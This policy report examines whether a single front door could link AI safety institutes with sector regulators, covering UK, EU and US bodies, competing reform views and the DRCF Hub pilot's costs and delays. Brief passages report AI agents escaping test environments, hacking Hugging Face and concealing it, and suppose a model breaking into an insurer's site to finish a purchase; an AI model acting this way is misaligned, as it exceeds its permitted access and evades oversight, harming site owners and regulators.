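# A single front door for frontier AI oversight: what joint advice services and regulatory sandboxes show

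## What a single front door is and which bodies oversee frontier AI

A single front door is one point of contact between a firm and several public bodies that each keep their own powers. The firm describes its product once, and the bodies work out which rules apply and who should reply. Governments have long offered this kind of service for routine matters such as registering a business, and more recently for digital products and AI.

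Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A single front door might connect the two kinds of body that oversee it. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, usually by agreement with the developers. Sector regulators have legal powers over one industry or one kind of harm, such as finance, data protection or medicines, and they oversee the products that banks and hospitals build on those models. If an institute finds that a model leaks confidential text, the data protection regulator needs to know, and so does the regulator of any hospital that has connected the model to its patient records. Several governments have experience of joint advice services and supervised trials for AI products, which is evidence on whether a single front door could link the institutes with the regulators.

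### Six services that share one name

A front door may direct a firm to the right body, advise it, test its product, waive a rule, decide its case, or take its reports. A government can offer one of these services without offering the rest.

At its simplest, a single front door directs firms to the right authorities, with officials reading a description of the product and naming those with an interest in it. This takes no legal power, and a wrong answer delays the firm but doesn't change its obligations.

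To advise a firm, officials must apply the rules to its own facts. A joint advice service gives the firm one coordinated answer from several regulators, usually free, informal and non-binding. The UK's AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded pilot, ran for twelve months from April 2024. According to DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), it offered free informal advice from four regulators on questions that fell within more than one of their remits. One published case concerned firms that use AI to assist financial advisers, which raised questions of both financial authorisation and data protection. A firm that receives informal advice still bears the legal risk, and the regulator that gave the advice can normally still investigate later.

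Testing produces evidence about how a product behaves, and it requires access to the product, computing equipment and skilled staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier models by April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A test result does not permit or forbid anything until an authority acts on it.

A waiver suspends a rule for one firm or one trial. Only the body that administers the rule can grant one, and only where the law allows it. Officials at a single front door can pass on a request and press for a quick reply, but they cannot grant a waiver on another body's behalf. Some regulatory sandboxes, which let a firm test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, include waivers. Advisory sandboxes offer guidance and supervised testing without waiving any rules.

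A decision, such as a licence, a fine or an order to stop selling, binds the firm, which can usually challenge it in court. A single front door can issue decisions only if the legislature has given it that power, or if each authority makes its own decision and the front door merely delivers them together.

When a front door takes reports, the firm instead supplies the information, typically about an accident or a safety test, and may receive nothing back. A report's value depends on whether the recipient is allowed to pass it to somebody who can act on it. That often requires an information gateway, a legal provision that lets one public body share a firm's confidential information with another.

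One scheme can combine several of these. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which instructs US agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether the government regards its model as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking ability. It could also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The label is a decision and the 30 days allow for testing, but the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. A firm told only that the US has a front door for frontier AI would not know which of these to expect.

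### Inconsistency, forum shopping and gaps

Supporters of a front door hope it will fix three problems with divided oversight. Inconsistency is when a firm gets different answers or orders from two authorities on the same facts. Forum shopping is when a firm arranges its affairs to fall under the most lenient authority available. A gap is a risk that no authority has both the duty and the power to deal with.

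A hypothetical product can illustrate all of them. Suppose a British firm sells an assistant that runs on another company's frontier model. The assistant reads a customer's bank statements and medical letters, then chooses and buys health insurance.

The firm cannot obey both regulators if their instructions are inconsistent. For example, the finance regulator might tell the firm to keep the medical facts behind every recommendation for six years, so that it can answer complaints, while the data protection regulator tells it to delete them once the purchase goes through.

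The firm could forum-shop by relabeling the assistant a "wellbeing guide" that only displays insurers' offers and moving the purchase button to a subsidiary in a country whose insurance supervisor rarely inspects firms. Customers would use the same software as before, but the firm would answer to a less strict authority.

Nobody has both the duty and the power to make the developer fix the underlying model before release. When an insurer's website rejects a purchase, the model sometimes breaks into the site to complete it. The finance regulator supervises the sale, and the data protection regulator supervises the use of personal records. AISI might discover the behaviour in testing, but it cannot order the developer to correct it. Such behaviour is plausible. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes agents running on an OpenAI model that escaped their test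 environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done.

These failures have different causes. Inconsistency arises when two authorities have power over the same facts and interpret their rules separately. They can often resolve it by talking to each other. In the example, the two regulators might agree that the firm should keep a locked record that staff open only when a customer complains. But if the statutes themselves contradict each other, a court or the legislature has to settle the conflict.

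A firm can forum shop only if authorities differ in strictness and the firm controls a fact that jurisdiction depends on, such as its place of registration or the label on its product. Joint advice changes neither condition, and could even help the firm by explaining in one free meeting which description of the product attracts the fewest rules. A better remedy is to tie jurisdiction to something the firm cannot easily move, such as where its customers are, or to let each authority see what the firm has told the others.

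A gap in oversight comes from missing law. Four regulators working together have only the powers that each already holds, so if none of them may order a developer to change a model, they cannot do so jointly. A front door can still reveal a gap, because its staff will notice questions that none of the regulators can take, but closing the gap requires legislation.

Fixing one failure can also worsen another. If Parliament created a regulator for frontier models, it would close the gap in the example but add another authority whose orders might clash with the finance regulator's. Putting a single authority in exclusive charge of the assistant would end the clash over medical records but remove an overseer who might have caught what the other missed. Whether a front door works therefore depends on which of the six services it offers and which failure troubles the firms and the public it is meant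 to serve.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

Of the UK, the EU and the US, only the EU has a law that expressly allows a public body to take a frontier model off the market.

| Body | What it may demand | What it may forbid | Must developers deal with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Nothing; it tests what developers choose to share | Nothing | No |
| UK: sector regulators | Information and records, within each one's remit | Conduct that breaks their own rules, such as unauthorised financial business or unlawful use of personal data | Yes, where a product or practice falls within the remit; building a frontier model does not in itself trigger a duty |
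| EU: AI Office | Documents, information and access to a model for evaluation | Sale or supply of the model in the EU; it may require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| US: CAISI | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Nothing | No |
| US: National Security Agency, under the June 2026 order | Nothing; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | Nothing | Not for access; the agency can label a model without the developer's consent |
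| US states: California now, New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; in Illinois also independent audits, from 2028 | In California, no power to block a release; the state enforces through fines | Yes, for large frontier developers |

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It calls itself a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for instance beneath its directors' open letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government expected its research to inform policymakers and produce technical tools for regulation, but gave it no powers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science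 and Trade Committee stated that AISI "is not a regulator". They added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The report lists ten gaps in the UK's framework.

British ministers have considered changing this. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a promise to put AISI on a statutory footing. The stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, which would not make it a regulator. Rough notes that by October 2026 the government had introduced no bill on the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it powers to make AI safety regulations, mainly to address illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a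 peer asked whether AISI would gain binding functions, and Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That policy makes the link between AISI and the sector regulators more important, because AISI has much of the knowledge about the models but lacks the regulators' powers.

Voluntary access has also proved easy to interrupt. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. Any front door that relied on AISI's findings would have had no early tests of new models during that time.

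The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than the UK's AISI. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can request documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most of the products built on these models, so the EU also has to connect the people who know the model with the people who know the product. Despite their different powers, the AI Office and AISI do much of the same technical work. *Looking ahead* (2025), a comparison of the two, recommends that they share methods for measuring risk and that each set its thresholds to suit domestic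 priorities.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts its mid-2025 budget at $10 million, roughly a tenth of AISI's. Like AISI, it depends on companies' consent. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work by Anthropic and OpenAI with both bodies in 2025, and CPO Magazine quotes a security executive on similar CAISI agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

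Executive Order 14409 did not make CAISI the front door. It does not name CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified benchmark. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, objected in Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can refuse access but cannot see or contest the "covered" label. Mingyan Liu also objected, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

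Binding duties in the US come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied to large frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois act as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a proposal for federal law to override state AI rules that it considers burdensome. The proposal had not become law by June.

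### The DRCF, and whether AISI has a place in it

The UK's nearest equivalent to a standing front door is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which ran the AI and Digital Hub. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and Ofcom (communications) formed it in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), at first an observer, became a full member in April 2021, according to the government page *The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2021). The founders said in DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* that online platforms called for closer cooperation than the regulators' existing contacts allowed. The forum still had the same four members in June 2026 (DRCF, 2026). Ministers treat it as a main channel for coordination on AI, and one named it in January 2026 when an MP asked how regulators work together (Parallel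 Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The DRCF has no powers of its own. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) describe it as a voluntary forum with no statutory basis or corporate existence, and date its founding to June 2020 rather than July. The four chief executives must agree unanimously on its work, and their joint decisions "cannot direct or compel" any member. The members split costs equally unless they all agree otherwise. A member may leave with notice of three months or until the end of the current annual workplan, whichever is longer. When the four regulators give a firm a joint answer, the answer's authority comes from each regulator's separate powers.

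AISI is not one of the DRCF's four members, and it could not become one under the current terms. Membership is open to independent public bodies with statutory powers for regulating digital services, and AISI is a unit of a government department with no such powers. The four regulators wrote that condition in 2022, a year before AISI existed, so they can hardly have had it in mind. In 2024/25 the DRCF also held quarterly roundtables with 13 non-member regulators, including the Bank of England, the Care Quality Commission and the medicines regulator, but its annual report does not list AISI among them. A lack of statutory powers does not explain that absence, because the list includes the Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry set up to police itself. AISI may be absent because it is not labelled a regulator.

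The two bodies could still have informal contact, and the department that houses AISI also paid for the AI and Digital Hub pilot. The terms of reference also offer a more direct route, since members may bring in organisations with significant expertise in digital technology as partners on particular projects, and AISI fits that description. Such a partnership would need no new law. Full membership would require all four regulators to rewrite their eligibility rule and then all four to vote AISI in.

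## Three views on how to coordinate the overseers

Bringing AISI into a DRCF project would suit people who think Britain already has the regulators it needs and that those regulators should answer firms together. Others want Parliament to create a body that can demand access to a frontier model and stop its release. A third group, whose arguments come mainly from the US, thinks the public is safer when several authorities check the same companies separately. Few people in any of these groups have written about a front door for frontier AI, so their likely position on one has to be inferred from what they have said about AI regulation or about government in general.

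### Existing regulators with a shared advice service

The UK government starts from existing law. In the hearing transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a company has the same legal responsibilities whether its product uses AI or an older statistical method such as linear regression. Data protection and equality law apply in both cases. On this reasoning, a firm with a new AI product already has many laws to follow, and its difficulty is finding out which ones apply.

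The makers of an assistant that reads a customer's bank statements and medical letters before buying insurance might need the finance regulator's permission, a lawful basis for handling health records and, if the software starts to interpret symptoms, the medicines regulator's approval. If they write to each regulator separately, each replies about its own rules, and none tells them about a question they forgot to ask. A large developer can pay lawyers to work this out, but a ten-person firm often can't. Reading the rules more closely doesn't always help either. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025) reports that when ministers proposed a national sandbox called the AI Growth Lab in October 2025, they acknowledged that much UK regulation predates AI and that many rules do not suit systems that learn and make decisions.

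Regulators who answer a firm together also find conflicts in their guidance. The government accepted in its 2021 National AI Strategy that relying on separate regulators could produce contradictory approaches and overlapping mandates, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two regulators can each publish sensible guidance without noticing that it clashes, because the clash appears only in particular cases. For example, instructions to keep records and to delete personal data can look compatible until a firm asks whether to keep a particular medical letter. Officials who have to sign a single reply must resolve the conflict, or at least tell the firm that they disagree. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the founding of the DRCF as an attempt to share good practice, avoid duplication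 and make the regulatory system more coherent.

Regulators can set up a joint advice service without new legislation. Each may already explain its own rules, and a firm that applies can usually agree to let them share what it submits. Ministers can also change or close the service after a year, which is much harder with a statutory regulator. When a gap appears, they can extend an existing regulator's remit, as they did when they dropped a plan for a new online safety regulator and gave the powers to Ofcom. Narayan described the same approach to chatbots, where the government asked Parliament for a power to bring in those that fell outside the Online Safety Act.

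techUK, the trade association for UK technology companies, welcomed the proposed Growth Lab. The Lab would either be a single government-led entry point that runs trials across sectors, with the sector regulators on its oversight committee, or a set of sandboxes each run by one lead regulator. techUK praised the proposal as a whole without choosing between these versions, and its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, said the value lay in getting AI more quickly into sectors with complex rules. This is only partial evidence of what the industry would think of a front door for frontier AI, because the Lab would temporarily suspend some rules, which goes beyond advice, and the government's examples were planning, clinical care and robotics rather than the release of new models.

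The government divides oversight of frontier models between AISI, which studies them before release and helps developers reduce the risks, and regulators, which enforce the law afterwards. Narayan told the committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, so that Ofcom can apply its powers with better knowledge of the technology. Neither he nor techUK proposed a front door for frontier AI, but their reasoning extends easily to one. A shared service would make the talks between AISI and Ofcom routine and bring in the other regulators. A bank or hospital could then ask about both its product and the underlying model. Developers might also speak more freely to officials who are advising them than to those deciding whether to fine them.

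The argument is weakest where there is no existing rule to explain. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, asked which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. Narayan gave one example, the statutory conditions on automated decision-making, and said that in most other areas regulators assess compliance after release. He thought AI was much more like the internet than a medicine. But in a written answer of April 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said the government's policy of regulating AI at the point of use covers the "vast majority" of systems, which leaves open what to do about the rest. In September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that ministers were keeping the full range of interventions under consideration.

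### One statutory body with power to stop a release

Byrne's committee thinks that voluntary arrangements cannot do this job, because a company can withdraw whenever its interests change. When the MPs opened their inquiry in October, Byrne said that companies should not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In their report a month later, the MPs argued that ministers accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. At present the developer decides, since it may release a model even if AISI thinks the model is dangerous. The committee wants new legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

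Timing is part of the case, because a regulator that acts at the point of use has to wait until somebody uses the product. The MPs cite AI agents that broke out of test environments. An agent that escapes during testing does its damage before there is any sale for a finance regulator to supervise. Releasing an open-weight model is also hard to undo. The developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can copy, alter and run it, and a later fine would not remove the copies. The MPs warn that such models are difficult to control after release and that Chinese developers are producing more of them.

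The developer also holds most of the evidence. At a hearing on 30 November 2026, Byrne told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). According to the evaluator, METR, Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but under a voluntary arrangement the company decides whether it is good enough. A statutory body could read such material in confidence and report its conclusions to ministers.

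Five days after that hearing, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said that independent testing before release should become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the £80 million a year that AISI receives. She argued for access and testing, and the article does not suggest that she asked for a new regulator.

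Ministers could create a single new body instead of giving each existing regulator stronger powers. The case for this is that a frontier model doesn't belong to any one sector, only a few companies build one, and governments struggle to hire people who can examine it. Dividing those people among four or more regulators would leave each with too few. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development through broad principles. It might require a developer to show that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon, but let the developer choose how to show it. Officials would then not have to rewrite the rules for every new training method.

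The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, came to a similar conclusion out of concern about discrimination, privacy and redress. It wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), counts fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections.

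Supporters of legislation do not all want the same institution. In their summary, the MPs on Byrne's committee describe the powers they think are missing and call for five overlapping approaches, but they do not name one regulator to hold those powers. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) outlines a proposal that the peer Lord Holmes first introduced in 2023. It would create a statutory AI Authority to coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor systemic risks, which puts the Authority about halfway between a shared advice service and a frontier regulator. Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that found 89% public support for an independent regulator.

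These proposals concern powers over companies, so applying them to a front door goes beyond what they propose. A joint advice service could help a hospital that builds on a frontier model, but it could not require the model's developer to hand over a document or delay a release. Supporters of a regulator might also fear that ministers would use the service as a reason not to legislate.

### Would a law cost Britain access to foreign models?

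Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, set out the government's position on 6 December 2026, when he told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his main worry, that Britain would legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his remark that dealing with the risks was not as easy as passing a law.

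He argues that because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, a British law cannot do much to slow the race between them. It can set conditions on what those companies sell in Britain, but a company that dislikes them can leave Britain out or release its model there later. British organisations mostly rent advanced AI through subscriptions and cloud services, so Business Quarter expects conditions on release to affect many industries at once. Reynolds added that Britain might lose the technology it needs to deal with the risks, leaving its hospitals and banks to defend themselves with older tools against attackers abroad who had newer ones.

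Officials have a narrower fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a report in *The Guardian* cited by Constantin. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had already described the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grew. Developers now show AISI their models partly because it has no power to punish them. If a regulator replaced AISI or could demand its files, developers might share less, and the British state could know less about frontier AI than it does today.

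Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever companies build it. Britain already does this for imported cars and medicines. Supporters of a law can add that voluntary access isn't secure either. In September AISI went 17 days without new American models at the White House's request, though no British law had provoked the request.

The EU offers some evidence against the claim that binding rules drive developers away. Its AI Office can order a model off the market, yet US companies have signed the EU's code of practice, according to OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*. But Britain is a much smaller market, and Ritchie and colleagues, who favour a UK regulator, concede that it lacks the EU's power to shape markets.

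A developer's reaction would probably depend on what the law required. A duty to let AISI test a model in confidence would take some staff time and create a risk of leaks. Several companies already accept this voluntarily, and few would abandon British customers to avoid it. A power to block a release is a bigger threat, because a delay could cost a developer months of revenue, and it might choose to launch in Britain last. Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger against a power to block models than against a power to inspect them. In Business Quarter's account, he names no company that has threatened to leave under either kind of law.

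Narayan had given a different reason at the 2026 Labour Party conference. He argued that British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought the copyright claim overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also concerns training in Britain, but the models that worry the MPs come mostly from abroad.

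Ministers and MPs agree more about the aim of testing than this exchange suggests. One of the four principles Burnham gave the MPs on 30 November was independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the AI companies. His government wants to get agreement on this through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, and has kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks finish. The MPs accept that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and they want an international convention as well as domestic law. They disagree with ministers about whether Britain should legislate before other countries agree to do the same.

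### Several separate overseers as a safeguard

A country with only one frontier AI regulator has no backup when that regulator makes a mistake. The classic argument for having several regulators is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), in which the American political scientist Martin Landau criticised reformers who treated every overlap between public bodies as waste. He pointed out that engineers duplicate important parts so that a system keeps working when one fails. He saw the same principle in the US Constitution, with its separate branches, two chambers of Congress and division of power between the federal government and the states.

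If two overseers each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. A third overseer like them would reduce this to one in a thousand.

The gain shrinks quickly when the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose each overseer still misses ten dangerous models in a hundred, but both miss the same five because they rely on the same faulty test. Each overseer's other five mistakes fall independently among the remaining 95 models and rarely coincide, so together the two miss about 5.3 models in a hundred instead of one. Adding a third overseer that uses the same test only reduces this to about 5.0.

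Landau's argument extends to front doors, though he did not write about them, because a front door can create a common cause of failure. If the staff who receive a firm's description misunderstand it, every regulator behind them starts from the same error. Joint answers carry a similar risk. Because the DRCF works by unanimity, a regulator with doubts about a product may drop them to reach a common position, and the firm may never hear of them. If all the regulators rely on AISI to understand a model, they will also share AISI's blind spots.

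A shared door can also blur responsibility. The finance regulator may assume that AISI has examined the model, while AISI assumes that the finance regulator has examined the product. Nobody checks what happens when the two are connected, and after an accident each can blame the other. Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, may become easier too. A company would need to win over one office instead of four, and officials who run a free service for firms have some reason to keep those firms happy.

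The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi support only part of this argument. Their *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) examines cases in which Congress gives several federal agencies authority over the same problem. They argued that merging the agencies will not solve the difficulties, and that overlap has benefits, including competition between agencies and better accountability. But agencies that ignore one another can lose those benefits by adopting conflicting policies. Freeman and Rossi therefore recommended duties to consult, written agreements and joint rule-making. A leading example of joint rule-making was the car standards that the US environmental and road safety agencies wrote together, each under its own statute. Their work counts against a single regulator for frontier AI but not against cooperation, and they might well accept a front door that left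 each authority free to reach its own conclusion.

American campaigners recently made a related case about frontier AI. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, which was working on a federal framework for AI. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked Congress to set a floor, meaning minimum federal rules that states may exceed. In March the administration had proposed a ceiling, under which federal law would override stricter state rules. The signatories warned against giving up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards.

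The letter is about state powers and doesn't mention redundancy or front doors, though its argument extends naturally to a case for redundancy. With a federal floor, California could still fine a developer if a federal regulator was too lenient. The signatories also want binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, because voluntary agreements cover only what companies accept. They agree with Byrne's committee on powers, but unlike supporters of a single regulator, they want other authorities to keep their own powers even after a strong national law exists.

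Having several overseers also puts a greater burden on firms, because each firm has to satisfy all of them. It also means more harmless models are blocked. If two authorities can each block a release, and each wrongly blocks one harmless model in ten, together they block 19 in 100, assuming their mistakes are independent. An authority may work less hard if it expects another to catch what it misses. Adding overseers also doesn't help much if none of them can act, and no UK regulator has power over the release of a frontier model as such.

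State laws may also become more alike. OpenAI counts the "harmonized approaches" of California, New York and Illinois among the building blocks of a US framework for frontier safety. Similar laws would be easier for developers to follow, but states that require the same evidence in the same form are more likely to miss the same problem.

### Where the disagreements can be tested

The case for shared advice depends on regulators giving quick, useful joint answers. If a joint reply takes longer than four separate ones, a firm with a product to launch will not wait for it. The DRCF's pilot provides evidence on this. People who prefer separate overseers would also want to know whether the regulators had resolved a conflict or had only agreed on wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

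Forum shopping depends largely on whether a firm can choose among regulators or must answer to all of them. If it can choose, each additional regulator gives it another chance to find a lenient one. If they all have jurisdiction at once, as state and federal governments would under a federal floor, the firm cannot avoid the stricter one. A single national regulator removes the choice within a country, but not between countries. An advice service does not change the firm's options.

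The dispute about gaps depends on how many serious risks already fall within some regulator's powers. If most do, better advice could deal with many of them, and a new regulator would add cost and possible conflict. If the worst risks arise in training or at release, where British regulators have few powers, advisers will mostly have to say that no regulator can act.

Firms' willingness to take part matters to all sides of this argument. A free, informal service may attract many small companies, but that is weak evidence that the few developers of frontier models would use it. Legal duties reach companies that would not volunteer, but Reynolds may be right that some of those companies would then avoid Britain. Experience with frontier developers, including those now subject to the EU's rules, is better evidence than enthusiasm for a sandbox.

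The hardest disagreement is about who decides whether a model is released. Suppose AISI finds a dangerous fault in a model a week before launch. With a shared advice service, AISI can warn the regulators and the developer, but the developer decides whether to delay. With a single regulator, officials answerable to Parliament decide. If several authorities can each stop the release, the most cautious one decides, even when all the others are satisfied that the developer has fixed the fault.

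## Can several regulators give one prompt answer? The UK pilot

From April 2024 to March 2025, the four DRCF regulators tried to answer companies' questions together through the AI and Digital Hub. They aimed to reply within eight weeks of accepting a question. The quickest reply took 93 days and the slowest 169, according to the DRCF's own account of the pilot, *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). Companies that got answers told the pilot's evaluators that the advice had helped. But the DRCF reports no comparison with separate answers to similar questions, so the pilot shows that joint advice was slow but not whether separate advice would have been quicker.

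### How the Hub handled a question

Before the pilot, the DRCF hired the consultancy EY Seren to find out what kind of help companies with new digital products wanted. EY Seren recommended a single point of contact that gave clear, practical advice to every type of innovator. The regulators spent November 2023 to March 2024 setting one up.

Companies applied through an online form. To qualify, a company's product had to use AI or other digital technology, be new or adapt something existing, and offer some benefit to consumers, businesses or the UK economy. The question also had to fall within the remits of at least two of the four regulators. According to the Hub's FAQ, companies of any size or sector could apply, as could law firms and consultants. If a question concerned only one regulator, Hub staff gave the company a contact there. The regulators could also turn a question down because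 the Hub was full or one of them was already investigating the product.

Once the regulators had accepted a question, one of them led the drafting. The others supplied sections on their own rules, and every regulator involved had to approve the final text through its own internal procedure. Policy and legal specialists from the four regulators did this work. A board made up of directors from each regulator and from the DRCF's central staff oversaw them and met every fortnight to settle problems. Since the DRCF cannot compel its members, the board could press a regulator to approve a draft but could not approve it on that regulator's behalf.

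The company received a single document, which covered only the rules in force when the regulators accepted the question and the facts the company had supplied. The company could ask for clarification, but the Hub did not offer continuing support, so a company that redesigned its product would have to apply again. The company could not advertise the advice as approval.

The advice did not protect applicants from enforcement. The regulators kept the right to pass concerns to colleagues and take action later, so applicants had to assume that the organisations advising them might also investigate them.

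### One question, three answers

The DRCF published anonymised versions of eight answers. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* lists their titles, whose topics include financial advertising, faulty third-party software, health discussion forums and requests to move personal data between services. All eight deal with products and services, and none is about whether a developer should release a frontier model.

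The last of them shows what a company could expect. "Business H" sells software that makes organisations' digital services easier to use. It translates text, reformats it for people with dyslexia, and answers written questions through an avatar on WhatsApp. Its customers were social housing providers, but it wanted to expand into job opportunities, financial information and customer support, and asked which rules it should consider. The ICO, the CMA and the FCA replied on 10 April 2025, and the DRCF published the reply as *Regulatory Considerations for Building AI-Powered Accessible Digital Services* (2025).

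The ICO told Business H to begin with a data protection impact assessment, including a map of how tenants' details move between the housing provider, Business H and its AI suppliers. The map would help show whether Business H was a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, or a "processor", which follows a controller's instructions. A processor relies on the controller's legal basis for using the data, so Business H needed to know its role before it could check that its use was lawful.

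The most useful passage concerned dyslexia. If Business H records that a user is dyslexic, it holds health data and must meet an extra legal condition, which it can avoid by offering the formatting to anyone and storing nothing about them. A small company could act on that the same day by changing what its software saves.

The CMA warned that consumer law could apply to Business H even if it never dealt with consumers directly, because its software would help other businesses sell to them. It advised the company to look for ways the software might harm consumers and to tell its clients enough about the software's performance that they could comply with the law themselves. Incomplete answers from the software could amount to a misleading omission. The CMA also repeated its view that consumer law can apply to companies that supply the underlying models, which matters to frontier developers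 as well as to Business H.

The FCA's part was the shortest. A firm needs FCA authorisation if it considers someone's finances and recommends a product, but not if it gives only general facts. The FCA then pointed to consultations on changing this boundary and said it planned to publish draft rules by mid-2025.

Each of these answers is sensible, but the regulators gave them in separate parts of the document, which states that each regulator is responsible only for the part within its own remit. The ICO warned that steering someone towards a loan might count as an automated decision with a significant effect on them, which data protection law restricts. The FCA explained when a recommendation needs authorisation. Both answers concern the same future feature, but neither refers to the other.

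Two parts of the advice may also conflict. Business H can avoid the extra condition on health data by not recording whether its users are dyslexic. But the CMA wants it to look for harm to consumers, and without that information Business H will find it harder to check whether its simplified text misleads dyslexic users. It could still check in other ways, for example by testing the software with volunteers, but the advice doesn't mention the conflict or how to resolve it.

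Some applicants asked directly about a conflict. In the DRCF's *Case Studies*, "Business C", which runs software that checks marketing material, wanted consistent standards for a financial promotion that appears both online, under FCA rules, and on television or radio, under Ofcom's. According to the DRCF's summary, the FCA and Ofcom explained how their rules intersect. This is closer to what supporters of a front door have in mind, because neither regulator could have given the whole answer alone.

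### What the pilot cost

The Hub received 30 applications. It gave full responses to nine companies and partial help to another eleven. The remaining ten did not meet the criteria or dropped out. The DRCF does not say what partial help consisted of.

The whole pilot cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 companies helped and about £141,000 for each full response. The second figure makes the Hub look too expensive because it leaves out the value of the partial help.

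| What is counted | Total | Per company helped (20) | Per full response (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including set-up | £1,269,248 | £63,000 | £141,000 |
| The delivery year only | £1,013,239 | £51,000 | £113,000 |
| Delivery year, without marketing, evaluation, website and events | £803,498 | £40,000 | £89,000 |

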